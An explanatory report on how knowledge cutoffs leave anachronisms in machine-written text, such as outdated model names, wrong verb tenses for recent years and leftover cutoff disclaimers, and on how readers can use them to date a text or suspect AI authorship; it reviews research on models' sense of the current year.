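# Knowledge Cutoffs and Temporal Anachronisms as Clues That a Language Model Wrote a Text

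## What is a knowledge cutoff, and how can a text's references date it?

A knowledge cutoff is the date after which a language model's training data contains little or nothing. A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word, which it learns to do from a very large collection of existing text. The model doesn't learn about events after that collection ends, but people may use it for years afterward, so its writing sometimes contains references that are out of date when it appears. Historians have long used such mismatches to date documents and expose forgeries, and readers can try the same with text they suspect a machine wrote.

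Take a short post on a company's blog:

> 20 November 2026. We moved our help desk over to GPT-5 last week. It's OpenAI's newest model, so we're still finding out what it can do, but the team is happy so far.

The help desk is invented, but GPT-5 is real. OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, launched it on August 7, 2025 and, as the technology site 9to5Mac recounts, followed it with GPT-5.1 that November and GPT-5.2 in December. Many more models came later, including GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which the release tracker endoflife.date lists as released on November 17, 2026, three days before the date on the post. The post is therefore wrong to call GPT-5 the "newest" model, but the rest of it is possible. OpenAI had announced GPT-5's retirement in June 2026 but left the model running for developers until December 11, so a firm could have moved its help desk to GPT-5 in November,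 although that would have been unwise.

A language model whose training data ended in the autumn of 2025 could easily make this slip, but so could an office manager who doesn't follow AI news, or one who drafted the post a year earlier and changed the date before publishing it. To infer more from the slip, a reader needs to know how a model comes to treat one product rather than another as new, and which of several dates the slip is evidence about.

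### How training fixes what a model knows

Training starts from the collection. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, one of its models, Anthropic (2026) lists in its Transparency Hub publicly available information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, meaning text that other models generated. The company filters this material and removes duplicates. A training program then works through the text and, at each position, has the model assign a probability to every word that might come next. It compares the result with the word that did come next and nudges the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that this word would get a slightly higher probability the next time. In symbols, training pushes up

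$$P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}),$$

the probability of the word in position $t$ given all the words before it. If the collection contains many sentences that call GPT-5 OpenAI's newest model, then "GPT-5" becomes a likely continuation of "OpenAI's newest model is". When training ends, the parameters stay as they are, and nothing that anyone publishes afterwards can change those probabilities.

Major updates to a model are rare, although a developer could in principle keep training it on recent text. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a benchmark for finding where a model's knowledge ends, gives two reasons. Further training is impractical for large models, and it risks catastrophic forgetting, in which the new data damages knowledge and abilities the model already had. So the cutoff mostly stays the same until the developer releases another model.

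This first stage of training produces a base model, which only continues text. Given the first half of a news report, it writes a plausible second half. Post-training, a later stage that uses example answers and feedback, turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Most people who generate text today use an assistant. Post-training can also add some later information, which is one reason a model's cutoff is less sharp than it sounds.

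A model's training data ends some months before its public release because post-training and the tests that follow it take time. Anthropic, for example, evaluates its models for abilities that could pose catastrophic risks before releasing them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a page of the company's developer documentation, gives that model a cutoff of April 30, 2026, and Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities* reported the start of its release on September 3, about four months later.

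April 30 is a reported cutoff, the date the developer publishes. A model's effective cutoff, the date up to which it actually knows a given subject, can be much earlier. Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data runs to July 2025 but that its knowledge is "most extensive and reliable" only through January 2025.

The gap between the cutoff and the last time anybody uses the model is longer and harder to pin down. According to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, Claude Opus 3's training data ended in August 2023. Its version identifier is dated February 29, 2024, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says it was retired from Anthropic's own developer service on January 5, 2026, almost two and a half years after the data ended. The gap is longer for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which has a cutoff of September 1, 2021, according to OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo*. The August 2026 version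 of OpenAI's *Deprecations* scheduled its last shutdown for October 23, 2026. A customer who used it until then would get text from a model with no training data from the previous five years.

A model may still produce text after its retirement date. Anthropic notes that cloud companies that resell access to Claude, such as Amazon, can set their own retirement schedules. Some developers also publish a model's parameters. Anyone who has downloaded a copy of such an open-weight model can run it for as long as they have a suitable computer, so nobody can say when its last text will appear. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), for example, ran experiments on Pythia, a family of open-weight research models whose training data ends in September 2020.

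### What the model has in front of it

A model can draw facts from its context as well as its parameters. The context is the text available to it when it produces the next word, including whatever it has already written. If a user pastes in a news story from this morning, the model can use it without any change to its parameters. A search tool adds such text automatically. Contexts have also grown. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo has room for 16,385 tokens (words or pieces of words), while its GPT-6 Astra has room for 1,050,000, enough for several long books.

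This makes the help-desk slip less useful as a clue. A model with an early cutoff can write an up-to-date post if someone supplies the facts, so a text without slips wasn't necessarily written by a person. A model can also repeat an outdated claim from a page in its context, in which case the slip reflects the age of the page rather than the model's cutoff.

When a model writes a story, a dialogue or a first-person post, the speakers whose words it generates are simulated characters. If a model wrote the help-desk post, then the "we" who moved the help desk last week is a simulated character. Judging by the post, that character lives in November 2026, while the model's training data may end a year earlier.

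### Four dates

If a model did write the post, four dates need to be kept separate. The training data ended at some time, say in October 2025. The developer released the model, perhaps in February 2026. Somebody used the model to generate the post, perhaps in November 2026 but possibly at another time. The claimed date, here 20 November 2026, is the date that the text gives or implies for its own writing or, in fiction, for its setting.

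Write $T$ for the end of the training data, $R$ for the release and $G$ for the moment of generation. For anyone outside the company that built the model,

$$T \le R \le G.$$

The claimed date doesn't have to follow this order. It may match $G$, as in an accurately dated blog post, or fall a century before $T$, as in a soldier's letter dated 1916 that someone asks an assistant to write for a novel. It may also be in the future.

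The ordering is useful because release dates are usually public. If a reader knows which model wrote a text, the model's release date sets a latest possible date for its training data. *LLMLagBench* calls this a hard upper bound for open-weight models and a less reliable one for models that a company offers only through its own service. A company can change the model it offers under the same name, whereas a published file stays the same.

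A model's writing can also imply an assumed present, which is the date it treats as now. The help-desk post's assumed present is sometime in the autumn of 2025, whatever date its heading gives. When no date is given, base models tend to place the present near the end of their training data. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* found this tendency in the verb tenses that the models favour after a given year. Because of this tendency, an assumed present can be a clue to $T$.

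### Outdated and premature references

An anachronism is any reference, assumption or wording that does not fit a text's claimed date. There are two kinds, and one is much stronger evidence than the other.

An outdated reference describes something as current even though something newer had replaced it by the text's claimed date. For example, a text dated November 2026 might call GPT-5 the newest model.

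A premature reference mentions something that did not yet exist at the text's supposed date. The classic case is the Donation of Constantine, a decree in which the Roman emperor Constantine supposedly granted wide powers to the pope. Its purported date is 315 or 317, but it mentions Constantinople, which received that name only in 330. In 1440, the Italian scholar Lorenzo Valla used anachronisms like this one to show that the decree was a forgery. Jeremy Bentham, writing on legal evidence in the early nineteenth century, put the mention of later facts first among the signs of a forged document, and the use of later words second.

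Both of Bentham's signs are premature references, a sensible place to start because a single one can refute a claimed date. If the date is true, such a reference is impossible or nearly so. An outdated reference can't refute a date by itself, because people often call a company by its old name or recommend a shop that has closed. A model with an old cutoff that writes about the present will mostly produce outdated references, which makes it harder to detect.

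### Earliest and latest dates

Archaeologists and historians call the earliest date that the evidence allows for an event its *terminus post quem* ("limit after which"), and the latest its *terminus ante quem* ("limit before which").

A hypothetical burial contains one coin from 1588, one from 1595, and others that are hard to read and could date from any year between 1590 and 1625. The burial took place in 1595 or later, because nobody can bury a coin before it is minted. This earliest possible date is called the terminus post quem, and it depends only on the latest securely dated coin. It would stay the same if the oldest coin turned out to be ten years older, but it would move to 1625 if a specialist showed that one of the doubtful coins was from that year.

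The coins do not establish the latest possible date for the burial. Coins circulate for decades, and the mourners put in whatever they had, so a burial from 1650 could contain no coins from the 1640s. A firm latest date has to come from something else, such as an undisturbed church floor over the grave that the building accounts date to 1640.

References in a text work much like the coins. The newest thing a text mentions sets the earliest date it could have been written. The help-desk post describes GPT-5 as a released product, so it can hardly be older than August 7, 2025. This method can fail if the writer was guessing, since the name GPT-5 was in circulation long before the product existed, and anyone can write today about a GPT-9. A detail that nobody could have foreseen, such as the result of a close election, is therefore better evidence than the next number in a series. The method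 can also fail if the text was edited, because a mention dates only the sentence that contains it, and someone may have added that sentence to an older text.

Missing mentions are weaker because they turn on what a writer would have chosen to include. Let $q$ be the probability that a text of a given kind, written after some event, would mention the event. If the text was written before the event, silence is certain. If it was written afterwards, silence has probability $1-q$. Silence therefore multiplies the odds in favour of "before" by

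$$\frac{1}{1-q}.$$

When a recipe doesn't mention a change of government, $q$ is practically zero and the factor practically 1, so the silence gives the reader no information. With $q = 0.05$ the factor is about 1.05. A factor of 10 requires a $q$ of 0.9, as might be the case when a survey of heads of government leaves out the election of a new one. Ten independent silences with $q = 0.2$ each give a combined factor of $1.25^{10}$, or about 9. But silences are seldom independent, since a writer with no interest in politics, for example, will leave out ten elections for the same reason.

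The help-desk post is stronger evidence than a text that merely fails to mention recent developments, because its writer tried to name the newest model and named an older one. A person who knew about GPT-6.2 Astra would presumably have named that. The strength of this evidence depends on how many people know about the newest model. If, for example, 60% of the people who might write such a post in November 2026 would name it correctly, the mistake multiplies the odds that a language model wrote the post by 2.5, which would not convince a sceptic. The name is also imprecise, since people who use GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2 may well just call it GPT-5.

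If a model wrote the post, the earliest and latest dates limit different things. The earliest date, August 7, 2025, applies to when the model generated the post. It also applies to the end of the training data, but only if the model learned about GPT-5 in training and not from a prompt such as "write a post about our move to GPT-5". The soft latest date, around the arrival of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, applies only to the model's knowledge of OpenAI's products. Someone could have run the model that winter or five years later. As with the church floor, a latest date for when the post was generated has to come from outside the text, such as from an archived copy of the page or an email server's record of when the message arrived.

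## Why do language models write as if the present were close to the end of their training?

If a model wrote the help-desk post, it could have picked up the assumption that now is the autumn of 2025 from its training text, without anyone programming it in. People write about the year they are living in as the present, and the training text contains nothing written after its cutoff date.

A sentence that begins "In 2019 there" would probably continue with "will" if someone wrote it in 2018, and with "was" or "were" if someone wrote it in 2022. Training data that ends in December 2023 includes four years of writing that looks back on 2019, so the past tense is the usual continuation. It includes very little that looks back on 2023, apart from pieces that people wrote late in the year about earlier months. Somewhere between 2019 and 2023, the past tense stops being the usual continuation, and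 a model that learns to predict the next word also learns where this happens. On this reasoning, the change should often fall slightly before the end of the data, because backward-looking sentences about a year take a while to outnumber the others.

In August 2026, Suze van Adrichem, Aditi Bhaskar and three colleagues at Stanford University reported where this shift happens in real models. Their study, *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, gets a year from a model in two ways, by looking at its verbs and by asking it for the date. The two methods often agree, but they measure different things.

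### Reading the year off the verb

In the first test, the researchers give a model the opening "In [year] there" and record the probability it assigns to each of five possible next words. "Was" and "were" count as past. "Is", "are" and "will" count together as present or future, because English often uses the present tense for future events, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled". In each of the 13 base models tested, these five words together receive more than 90% of the probability on average over the years 1950 to 2050, so the test leaves out little by ignoring other continuations.

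The associative current year, or tense year for short, is the first year for which the past tense is the less likely choice:

$$\text{tense year} = \min\{\,y : P_y(\text{past}) < P_y(\text{present or future})\,\}.$$

Here $P_y$ is the probability the model assigns after "In $y$ there". If a model gives the past tense 70% for 2021, 55% for 2022 and 40% for 2023, its tense year is 2023. The researchers call this year "associative" because it comes from the association between a year and a verb. The prompt contains no question about the date.

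Across the 13 base models, the tense year differed from the year of the training cutoff by an average of 0.85 years. It was right for four models, one or two years early for eight, and a year late for one. An earlier method by Jeffrey Cheng and colleagues, which looks for the month whose text a model predicts best, was off by an average of 2.71 years on the same models, and nearly all of its error came from the newer ones. The researchers also tried a version of the test that names a month as well as a year.

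| Base model | Training data ends | Tense year | Tense month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | September 2020 | 2020 | January 2021 |
| Pythia-6.9B | September 2020 | 2019 | July 2020 |
| RedPajama-7B | June 2023 | 2021 | January 2023 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 2022 | April 2023 |
| OLMo 2 1B | December 2023 | 2023 | January 2024 |
| OLMo 2 7B | December 2023 | 2024 | January 2029 |

Naming the month only reduced the average error to 0.75 years. More than half of the remaining error came from OLMo 2 7B, which changed tense five years too late. An estimate to the month can therefore be far less precise than it looks.

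Van Adrichem and colleagues also found the change from past to present tense with six other openings, such as "In the magic show in [year], there magically", and with twelve pairs of sentences in which the verb comes before the year, such as "The mood was celebratory in [year]" and "The mood is celebratory in [year]". However, the figure of 0.85 years comes from the single opening "In [year] there", and all the tests were in English. Mandarin verbs don't change their form for tense, so a Mandarin version would need a different design.

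The test also requires access to the model's probabilities. Someone who has only a finished text sees only the verb that was chosen in each place, and the text may have no sentence that puts a recent year next to a verb.

### Where the tense year comes from

The researchers could check the explanation about backward-looking sentences against OLMo 2 because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data. OLMo 2's base models are trained first on a large general collection of web text and then on a smaller, more carefully selected one. The researchers took a sample of each collection and counted verbs in two ways. One count used only the exact words "In [year] there" followed by one of the five verbs. The other used any sentence, or piece of a long one, that contained "in [year]" and one of the verbs. They then calculated a tense year from each count, as they would for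 a model.

For the first-stage data, the exact-words count gave 2020 and the looser count gave 2017, while the models' tense years were 2021 (1B) and 2022 (7B). For the second-stage data, the exact-words count gave 2024 and the looser count gave 2023, and the models' tense years moved to 2023 (1B) and 2024 (7B). They then stayed about the same through post-training. The tense year therefore seems to come from plain word statistics in the pre-training text. The second-stage data moved it despite being the smaller collection, which suggests that text used late in training can have more influence than its share of the total would imply.

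The researchers also looked for where in OLMo 2 7B a year determines the tense of a verb. They ran the model on one prompt with a past year and another with a future year, then copied a single number from one run into the other. This number was a particular weighted sum of the values that the network computes at the year. If it carries the tense, the verb should change to suit the year in the prompt the number came from. They found such a number in layers 4 to 22, while a randomly chosen weighted sum had no systematic effect. In the early layers, the swap worked even when the number came from "1789" in an arithmetic problem.

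This resembles the way models recall facts, in that the model seems to retrieve a tense for the year in the sentence as it would retrieve the capital of a country. It also suggests that the model doesn't use a stored "today" to choose the verb, and that "now" is just the point where the retrieved tenses change.

### Asking for the year

The second measure is the declarative current year, or declared year. The researchers used ten prompts that call for the current year, such as "Today, the year is" for base models and "As of today, what is the year?" for assistants. They averaged each model's most likely answer over the prompts.

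Base versions of OLMo 2 did badly at stating the current year. After the first stage of training, the declared year was 2015 for the 1B model and 2016 for the 7B model. After the second stage, it was 2011 for the 1B model and still 2016 for the 7B model, even though the data ran to December 2023. The 1B model's answers after the second stage had a standard deviation of 15 years across prompts, and its average confidence in them was about 6%. A likely reason is that a base model continues a document, and a document containing the words "Today, the year is" could come from any year or be fiction.

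The results changed after supervised fine-tuning, the first step of post-training, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Both models now answered 2023 on every prompt, with an average confidence of 60% for the 1B model and 52.5% for the 7B model.

To find out why, the researchers repeated the fine-tuning of the 1B model with altered examples. In one version they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, which left about three quarters of the examples. That model still gave the same year however they worded the question, but the year was 2021 and its confidence was only 19%. In other versions they kept the examples and shifted all the years in them by a fixed amount. When they added 200, the model gave the year as 2223. So training a model to answer questions makes its answer consistent, while the years in the examples largely determine which year it gives.

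The year implied by a model's verb tenses therefore depends on the pre-training text, while its declared year depends on the post-training examples. The two years agree in OLMo 2 because both sets of data point to about 2023. They could differ if a developer reused old example answers with a new base model.

### Facts lag behind the verbs

Verbs are a better guide to the cutoff than facts. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried to recover the current year from 18 facts that change regularly, such as the host of the latest Summer Olympics or the most recent winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, wording each prompt three ways. The base OLMo 2 models gave the answer that was right at their cutoff only 4% of the time. They gave a real but older answer 81% of the time and made one up the other 15%. After fine-tuning, the models declined to answer 54% of the prompts and gave the up-to-date answer to 25%.

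The researchers also replaced the year in the verb test with an event, as in "During the Summer Olympics in Los Angeles, there". Those Games are in 2028, but the past tense was still more likely. The models apparently didn't work out the event's date before choosing the verb, so the change of tense depends on the year being in the sentence.

Older work on a larger set of facts found the same lag. *Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) used 20,148 questions built from Wikipedia tables, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. It compared a model's answers with the correct ones for each year. Llama 2, a Meta model with a cutoff of September 2022, scored best against the answers for 2019.

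One possible reason, Zhao and colleagues speculate, is that the training data contains less about recent years. People keep writing about a football season or a government for years, so the latest facts have had the least time to accumulate mentions when data collection ends. But Llama 2 had not missed all the newer facts. The researchers fine-tuned it on questions with their 2022 answers, choosing questions it already had some chance of getting right. Its score on other questions, marked against the 2022 answers, then rose by up to 62% in relative terms, with no date in the prompt. The model must have already learned at least some of these newer answers but given older ones instead.

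This makes the help-desk post harder to date. Even a model trained on data from well into 2026 could call GPT-5 the newest model if its training data described GPT-5 that way far more often than any of its successors.

Other attempts to find a model's "present" have given less tidy results. In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) had 12 models rate how similar pairs of years are, using every year from 1525 to 2524. Larger models tended to distinguish more finely between years near some reference point and to treat distant years as much alike. The researchers estimated that point as 2024 for GPT-4o, 2020 for Qwen2.5-72B, 2011 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2010 for Llama 3.1 70B. They warn that other properties of the numbers affect these estimates, and it would be unwise to read much into them. The verb test gives 2022 for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, compared with the 2010 estimated here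 for Llama 3.1 70B.

### What happens when someone states the date

An obvious remedy is to tell the model the date, and software often does this without the user noticing. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) reports that many recent open models from Meta, Mistral, IBM, Hugging Face and OpenAI come with a chat template, code that arranges the user's message into the form the model expects and inserts a date into a hidden introduction. The date is almost always today's, taken from the computer's clock. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 could give the date even with an empty system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), because OpenAI adds the date on its own servers. Some templates, including those for Mistral's model and IBM's Granite, leave the date out if a developer supplies a system prompt.

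The inserted date affects what a model writes even when the subject has nothing to do with time. Zahran and colleagues gave six models the same school-style questions, mathematics problems, writing instructions and programming tasks under different dates from 2024 to 2026. When one date was swapped for another, the wording changed in 38% to 81% of answers, depending on the model. But much of this seems to be noise. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tried the dates of 2024 on nine models and found that accuracy on multiple-choice tests varied by up to six percentage points, but no date was consistently better than another. On one model, rewording the system prompt caused as much variation in accuracy as changing the date.

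Van Adrichem and colleagues tested whether stating a date also changes the model's assumed present. They used the system prompt "The current year is [target year]" for every year from 1900 to 2250 on two fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2 1B. One had ordinary fine-tuning, and the other had a system prompt with the year 2023 throughout its fine-tuning.

| Version of OLMo 2 1B | Declared year matches the stated year | Tense year matches the stated year |
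|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.7% | 1.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a stated year | 94.6% | 1.7% |

A model can thus learn to repeat the date it is given while its verbs hardly respond. But the 1.7% figure overstates the failure for everyday use. It amounts to six of the 351 years, and most of those years matter little in practice, since few people need an assistant to write as if it were 1931 or 2223. The year at which the tense changed stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever date the prompt gave, so all six matches must lie among those twelve target years, a success rate of about half in the range where assistants work. With 2029 in the prompt, the tense changed at 2029. With 2017 it changed at 2020, and with 2041 at 2024. A stated date seems able to move the verbs by a few years, but not dependably.

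Larger models did better in some cases. The researchers repeated the test on nine models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 families. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, declared the stated year every time and used verbs that matched it for 53.3% of the target years. Size alone doesn't explain this, because Qwen3.5-9B also declared the right year every time but used matching verbs for only 1.1%. Gemma 3 4B was better at matching its verbs to the year, which it did for 39.9% of the target years, than at declaring the right year, which it did for 23.1%.

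Fine-tuning the model didn't make the two years match either. The researchers fine-tuned eight versions of OLMo 2 1B on examples with shifted years, with target years from 1988 to 2223. The declared year came within a year of the target in all eight versions, but the tense year matched the target only for 2029. It was 2040 for the 2041 target and 2050 for the 2058 target. It stayed at 2020 for 1988, 2005, 2008 and 2017, and was 2022 for 2223.

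Weight editing, which alters a small set of parameters to change specific associations, worked better on whichever measure it targeted. An edit aimed at the declared year matched all eight target years but left the tense year between 2020 and 2023. An edit aimed at the verbs made the tense year match five targets exactly and come within six years of the other three, but the declared year remained 2022 or 2023. None of the researchers' methods moved both years together.

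### What this means for a finished text

If these results carry over to ordinary writing, a model that has today's date in its context can state the date correctly and still use the wrong tense for a recent year. Suppose a model's data ends in December 2023 and someone uses it in November 2026 to write a town newsletter. The heading could be right, and the third paragraph could still contain this:

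> In 2025 there will be two new tram lines.

The years a model is most likely to mistake for the future are those between its cutoff and the date of writing, here 2024 and 2025. They are past for the reader, but people mostly wrote about them as the future in the training data.

This is an inference from the verb test. The Stanford researchers measured the next word after a very short opening and didn't have models write newsletters. In a real newsletter, "will" becomes much less likely if the previous paragraph is about the opening of the tram lines. The researchers also tested only open models with up to 27 billion parameters, not commercial assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude. It would be easy to have several current assistants write a few thousand dated articles and count the wrong tenses, and the result would be more useful to a reader than the verb test.

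The evidence from commercial assistants is so far anecdotal. Landymore (2026), in *Google's AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027*, asked several of them in January 2026 whether 2027 was next year. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ChatGPT both said no and then corrected themselves, Claude after correctly giving the date as Thursday, January 15, 2026. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, gave the current year as 2026 and next year as 2028. Gemini 3 answered correctly.

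Sonnet 4.5's training data ended in July 2025, when "no" was the correct answer, so its first reply is consistent with the idea that a model can follow an old association even when it has the right date. But Landymore reports single conversations, and the question tests simple arithmetic with years more than it tests the use of tense. The error is also easy to miss because, if the model corrects it at all, someone who asks for an article will usually see only the corrected version.

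## What outdated references and assumptions appear in generated text?

Most readers would miss a wrong verb tense. Other signs are much easier to notice, and a few generated texts even include a statement that a model wrote them, along with its knowledge cutoff. More often, the text contains an old name, an old price or the wrong year. In the least obvious cases, the only clue is something the text leaves out.

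### Cutoff disclaimers

In November 2023, somebody added the words "As of my last knowledge update in January 2022, I don't have specific information" to Wikipedia's article on the Chester Mental Health Center, a psychiatric hospital in Illinois. Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing, written by volunteer editors who look for undisclosed machine-written text, gives this edit as its example of a knowledge-cutoff disclaimer. Older models such as GPT-3.5 often included these disclaimers in their answers. Whoever made the edit had evidently pasted the answer in without reading it.

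Researchers have done the same in journal papers. *Papers with Evidence of AI Writing*, a guide from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology Library, shows a published paper that contains the words "knowledge cutoff in September 2021". That is the cutoff OpenAI reports for GPT-3.5 Turbo. No other trace gives a cutoff date outright, but the model generated the date, so it could be wrong.

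The number of such papers found depends on the database searched. 404 Media's *Scientific Journals Are Publishing Papers With AI-Generated Text* reported 115 results on Google Scholar for "As of my last knowledge update". In March 2024, The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Latest Crisis* searched the Dimensions research database and found only six articles with the phrase. Four were about ChatGPT and had good reason to quote it, leaving two suspicious articles out of nearly 5.7 million. The Polish researcher Artur Strzelecki searched for a wider set of chatbot phrases, including "as an AI language model", and found them in 89 papers in the higher-ranked half of the journals in the Scopus database, according to Science in Poland.

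Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Have Thoroughly Infiltrated Scientific Publishing* found the phrase "last knowledge update" once in 2020 and 136 times in 2022. But ChatGPT opened to the public on November 30, 2022, so it can hardly have produced 136 papers published by the end of that year. Some journals may have put late papers into issues dated 2022. The magazine also warns that its search couldn't exclude papers about AI, and that the databases hold more than peer-reviewed articles.

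By 2026, cutoff disclaimers have become rare in new text, at least on Wikipedia. An earlier version of the editors' guide, described in The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing, according to Wikipedia editors*, still listed them among the slips to look for. The current version lists them as "historical indicators" from 2022–2023. Its October 2026 list of the most common signs in newly added text omits them but includes hedging about sources, misplaced formatting code and machine-written edit summaries. The list is based on editors' observations and gives no counts.

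This hedging is the nearest modern equivalent of the cutoff disclaimer, and Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing describes how it changed. When chatbots gained search tools, they began to mention the limits of their search results instead of a cutoff date. A sentence added to an article on a Czech mountain in March 2025 said that information about its animals was "limited in the provided search results". Since about mid-2026, chatbots have tended to comment on how much readers should trust a claim. An August 2026 edit says that a legend "should be treated as religious tradition rather than as an archaeological explanation".

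The newer hedges contain no date, but their form still roughly indicates when the text was written. According to the guide, the mid-2026 form was almost unheard of before then, and an edit from before July 2026 that contains it is much less likely to be machine-written. Some words also help date a text. ChatGPT overused "delve" in 2023 and early 2024, and the word dropped off sharply in 2025. Such habits suggest a generation of models and when people used them, but not where the training data ended. People also pick up words from chatbots.

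### Former office-holders, old prices and old rules

An outdated fact can appear in an ordinary sentence, with no disclaimer to alert the reader. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) tested how often models produce such facts when asked for a name. Their 3,511 questions, which covered 1,342 facts, asked who held a position or owned something in a given year between 2010 and 2026. The facts concerned heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organisations, and owners of companies or other property. For each fact, the researchers took the full list of holders, with dates, from Wikidata, a public database, as it stood on April 27, 2026.

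They then sorted each answer by whether the correct holder had taken over after the model's cutoff and by which person the model named instead. The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B (cutoff September 2022) and Gemma 2 9B (cutoff June 2024).

| Category | Correct holder took over after the cutoff? | The model's answer | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | The correct holder | 279 | 763 |
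| Anachronism | No | Someone whose tenure had ended before the cutoff | 130 | 545 |
| Stale recall | Yes | Someone whose tenure had ended before the cutoff | 190 | 71 |
| Obsolete-current | Yes | The holder at the cutoff | 165 | 56 |
| Confabulation | Yes | A name not on the list of holders | 864 | 135 |
| Other wrong answers | No | Mostly names not on the list | 1,611 | 1,907 |
| Excluded or other | | | 272 | 34 |

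In this study, "anachronism" covers only cases where the model could have learned the right answer before its cutoff but named another past holder. For example, when asked who owned the computer maker Dynabook in 2020, Llama 2 answered Toshiba, although Sharp owned it by then. Elsewhere in this report, the term also includes stale recall and obsolete-current answers.

Obsolete-current answers, the errors a reader would expect from a model with a cutoff, made up only 14% of Llama 2's errors on facts that had changed and 21% of Gemma's. In one such answer, Llama 2 named Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024. He was governor when its data ended and left office a few months later. Both models more often named someone who had already left the position by the cutoff. For example, Llama 2 named Thomas Tuchel as the 2026 coach of the football club Paris Saint-Germain, which he had left in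 December 2020. Most often, the models gave a name that had never been correct, and a reader who checked it could not link the error to any date.

Gemma's results give less support for treating a former office-holder as a sign of an old cutoff. In 127 answers about facts that had changed since its cutoff, it named the person in office at the cutoff or someone who had left earlier. It also wrongly named a past holder in 545 answers about facts that had not changed, so most of these errors had nothing to do with events after its training. The gap between Gemma and Llama 2 is partly a result of the test, because Llama 2's earlier cutoff left 21 more months in which facts could change.

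These counts are weak evidence of how often a current assistant would make such errors. The study tested six open models, all small (2 to 9 billion parameters) and old (cutoffs from September 2022 to June 2024). The models answered in a few words without a search tool, and many questions were obscure, such as one about the coach of the Croatian football club NK Lokomotiva. Most people who ask an assistant to write a newsletter use a much larger model and choose better-known subjects.

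Elbadry and colleagues also tested ways to detect outdated answers from inside the model. A common method flags answers where the model spreads its probability over many possible words, since this often means that it is guessing. With the threshold they chose, this method missed an average of 55% of outdated answers, and 31% of outdated answers had less spread than the typical correct answer. A simple classifier trained on the values inside the network did much better. Given one fact that had changed since the cutoff and one that hadn't, it ranked the changed one higher 83% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. However, nobody can run that classifier on a finished text. The low spread suggests that outdated names will often appear without any hedge.

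The test didn't cover prices, laws or products, but these can go out of date in the same way. In 2024, many American business websites urged small companies to report their owners to the US Treasury before January 1, 2025. In March 2025, the Treasury exempted domestic companies. A model with data up to late 2024 would have learned from the warnings but not from news of the exemption, so it could easily tell a bakery in Ohio to file a form that is no longer required. Prices are simpler to check. The US Postal Service raised the price of a first-class stamp from 73 to 78 cents in July 2025, so a text that gives 73 cents as the current price is out of date.

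### The wrong year

A web page often has a copyright line at the bottom, and a model writing the page has to put a year after the © sign. If the context contains no date, the model will most likely choose a year that often followed that sign in its training data. Titles can be outdated in the same way. In November 2026, a model could title an article "The Best Budget Laptops of 2024" even though the user wanted the best of 2026.

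A December 2025 edit to Wikipedia's article on the politician Dmitry Kuznetsov may be a real example. Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing reproduces the edit, in which one citation has a placeholder instead of a web address. The citation still gives an access date of July 21, 2024, about seventeen months before the edit. Nobody could have visited a page with no address, so the date does not record a real visit.

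The guide includes the edit as an example of leftover placeholders and doesn't discuss the date. The model may have treated mid-2024 as the present, but it may also have copied the date from another citation, or the editor may have had the draft since 2024. A model can also leave most of a date unfilled, as in an edit from November 2025 that has the right year in this field but X's for the month and day.

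The wrong year can do more damage in a search query, which readers never see. Suppose someone asks an assistant for advice on laptops in November 2026, and the model searches for "best budget laptops 2024". The search returns pages from 2024, and the model writes an article that agrees with them and recommends laptops that shops stopped selling a year ago. A reader might wrongly conclude from the old laptops that the model had no internet access.

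### Old functions and model names in code

Outdated computer code is unusually easy to identify because developers publish the date of each change. In January 2022, the developers of pandas, a widely used Python library for tables of data, deprecated its `append` function for adding rows, which means that the function still worked but they advised against using it and planned to remove it. They removed it in April 2023. By then, years of tutorials and forum answers had used `append`, so a model with a later cutoff could still write it.

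An outdated function is more likely to survive in published code if the program still runs. A program that uses `append` stops with an error in recent versions of pandas, so the programmer will probably fix it before publishing the code. If a function is deprecated but not yet removed, the code still runs, perhaps with a warning, and the old function can stay there for years.

Outdated AI model names cause similar problems. Many programs send text to a language model, and their code has to specify which one. A model trained on examples from 2023 may well write `gpt-3.5-turbo`, since many of those examples used it. Until the scheduled shutdown of `gpt-3.5-turbo` in October 2026, the program's users would get an outdated model but no error message. After the shutdown, the request will fail.

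### Past events still to come, and events left out

The 2026 football World Cup ended on July 19, 2026. For years before the tournament, articles explained that it "will be" the first with 48 teams. A model with a cutoff in early 2026 could repeat this in a text dated November 2026. The Stanford verb test gives some reason to expect this error, because the tournament's name includes the year. The error is easy to miss because only the tense is wrong. A person who reuses a paragraph from 2025 without rereading it can also make it.

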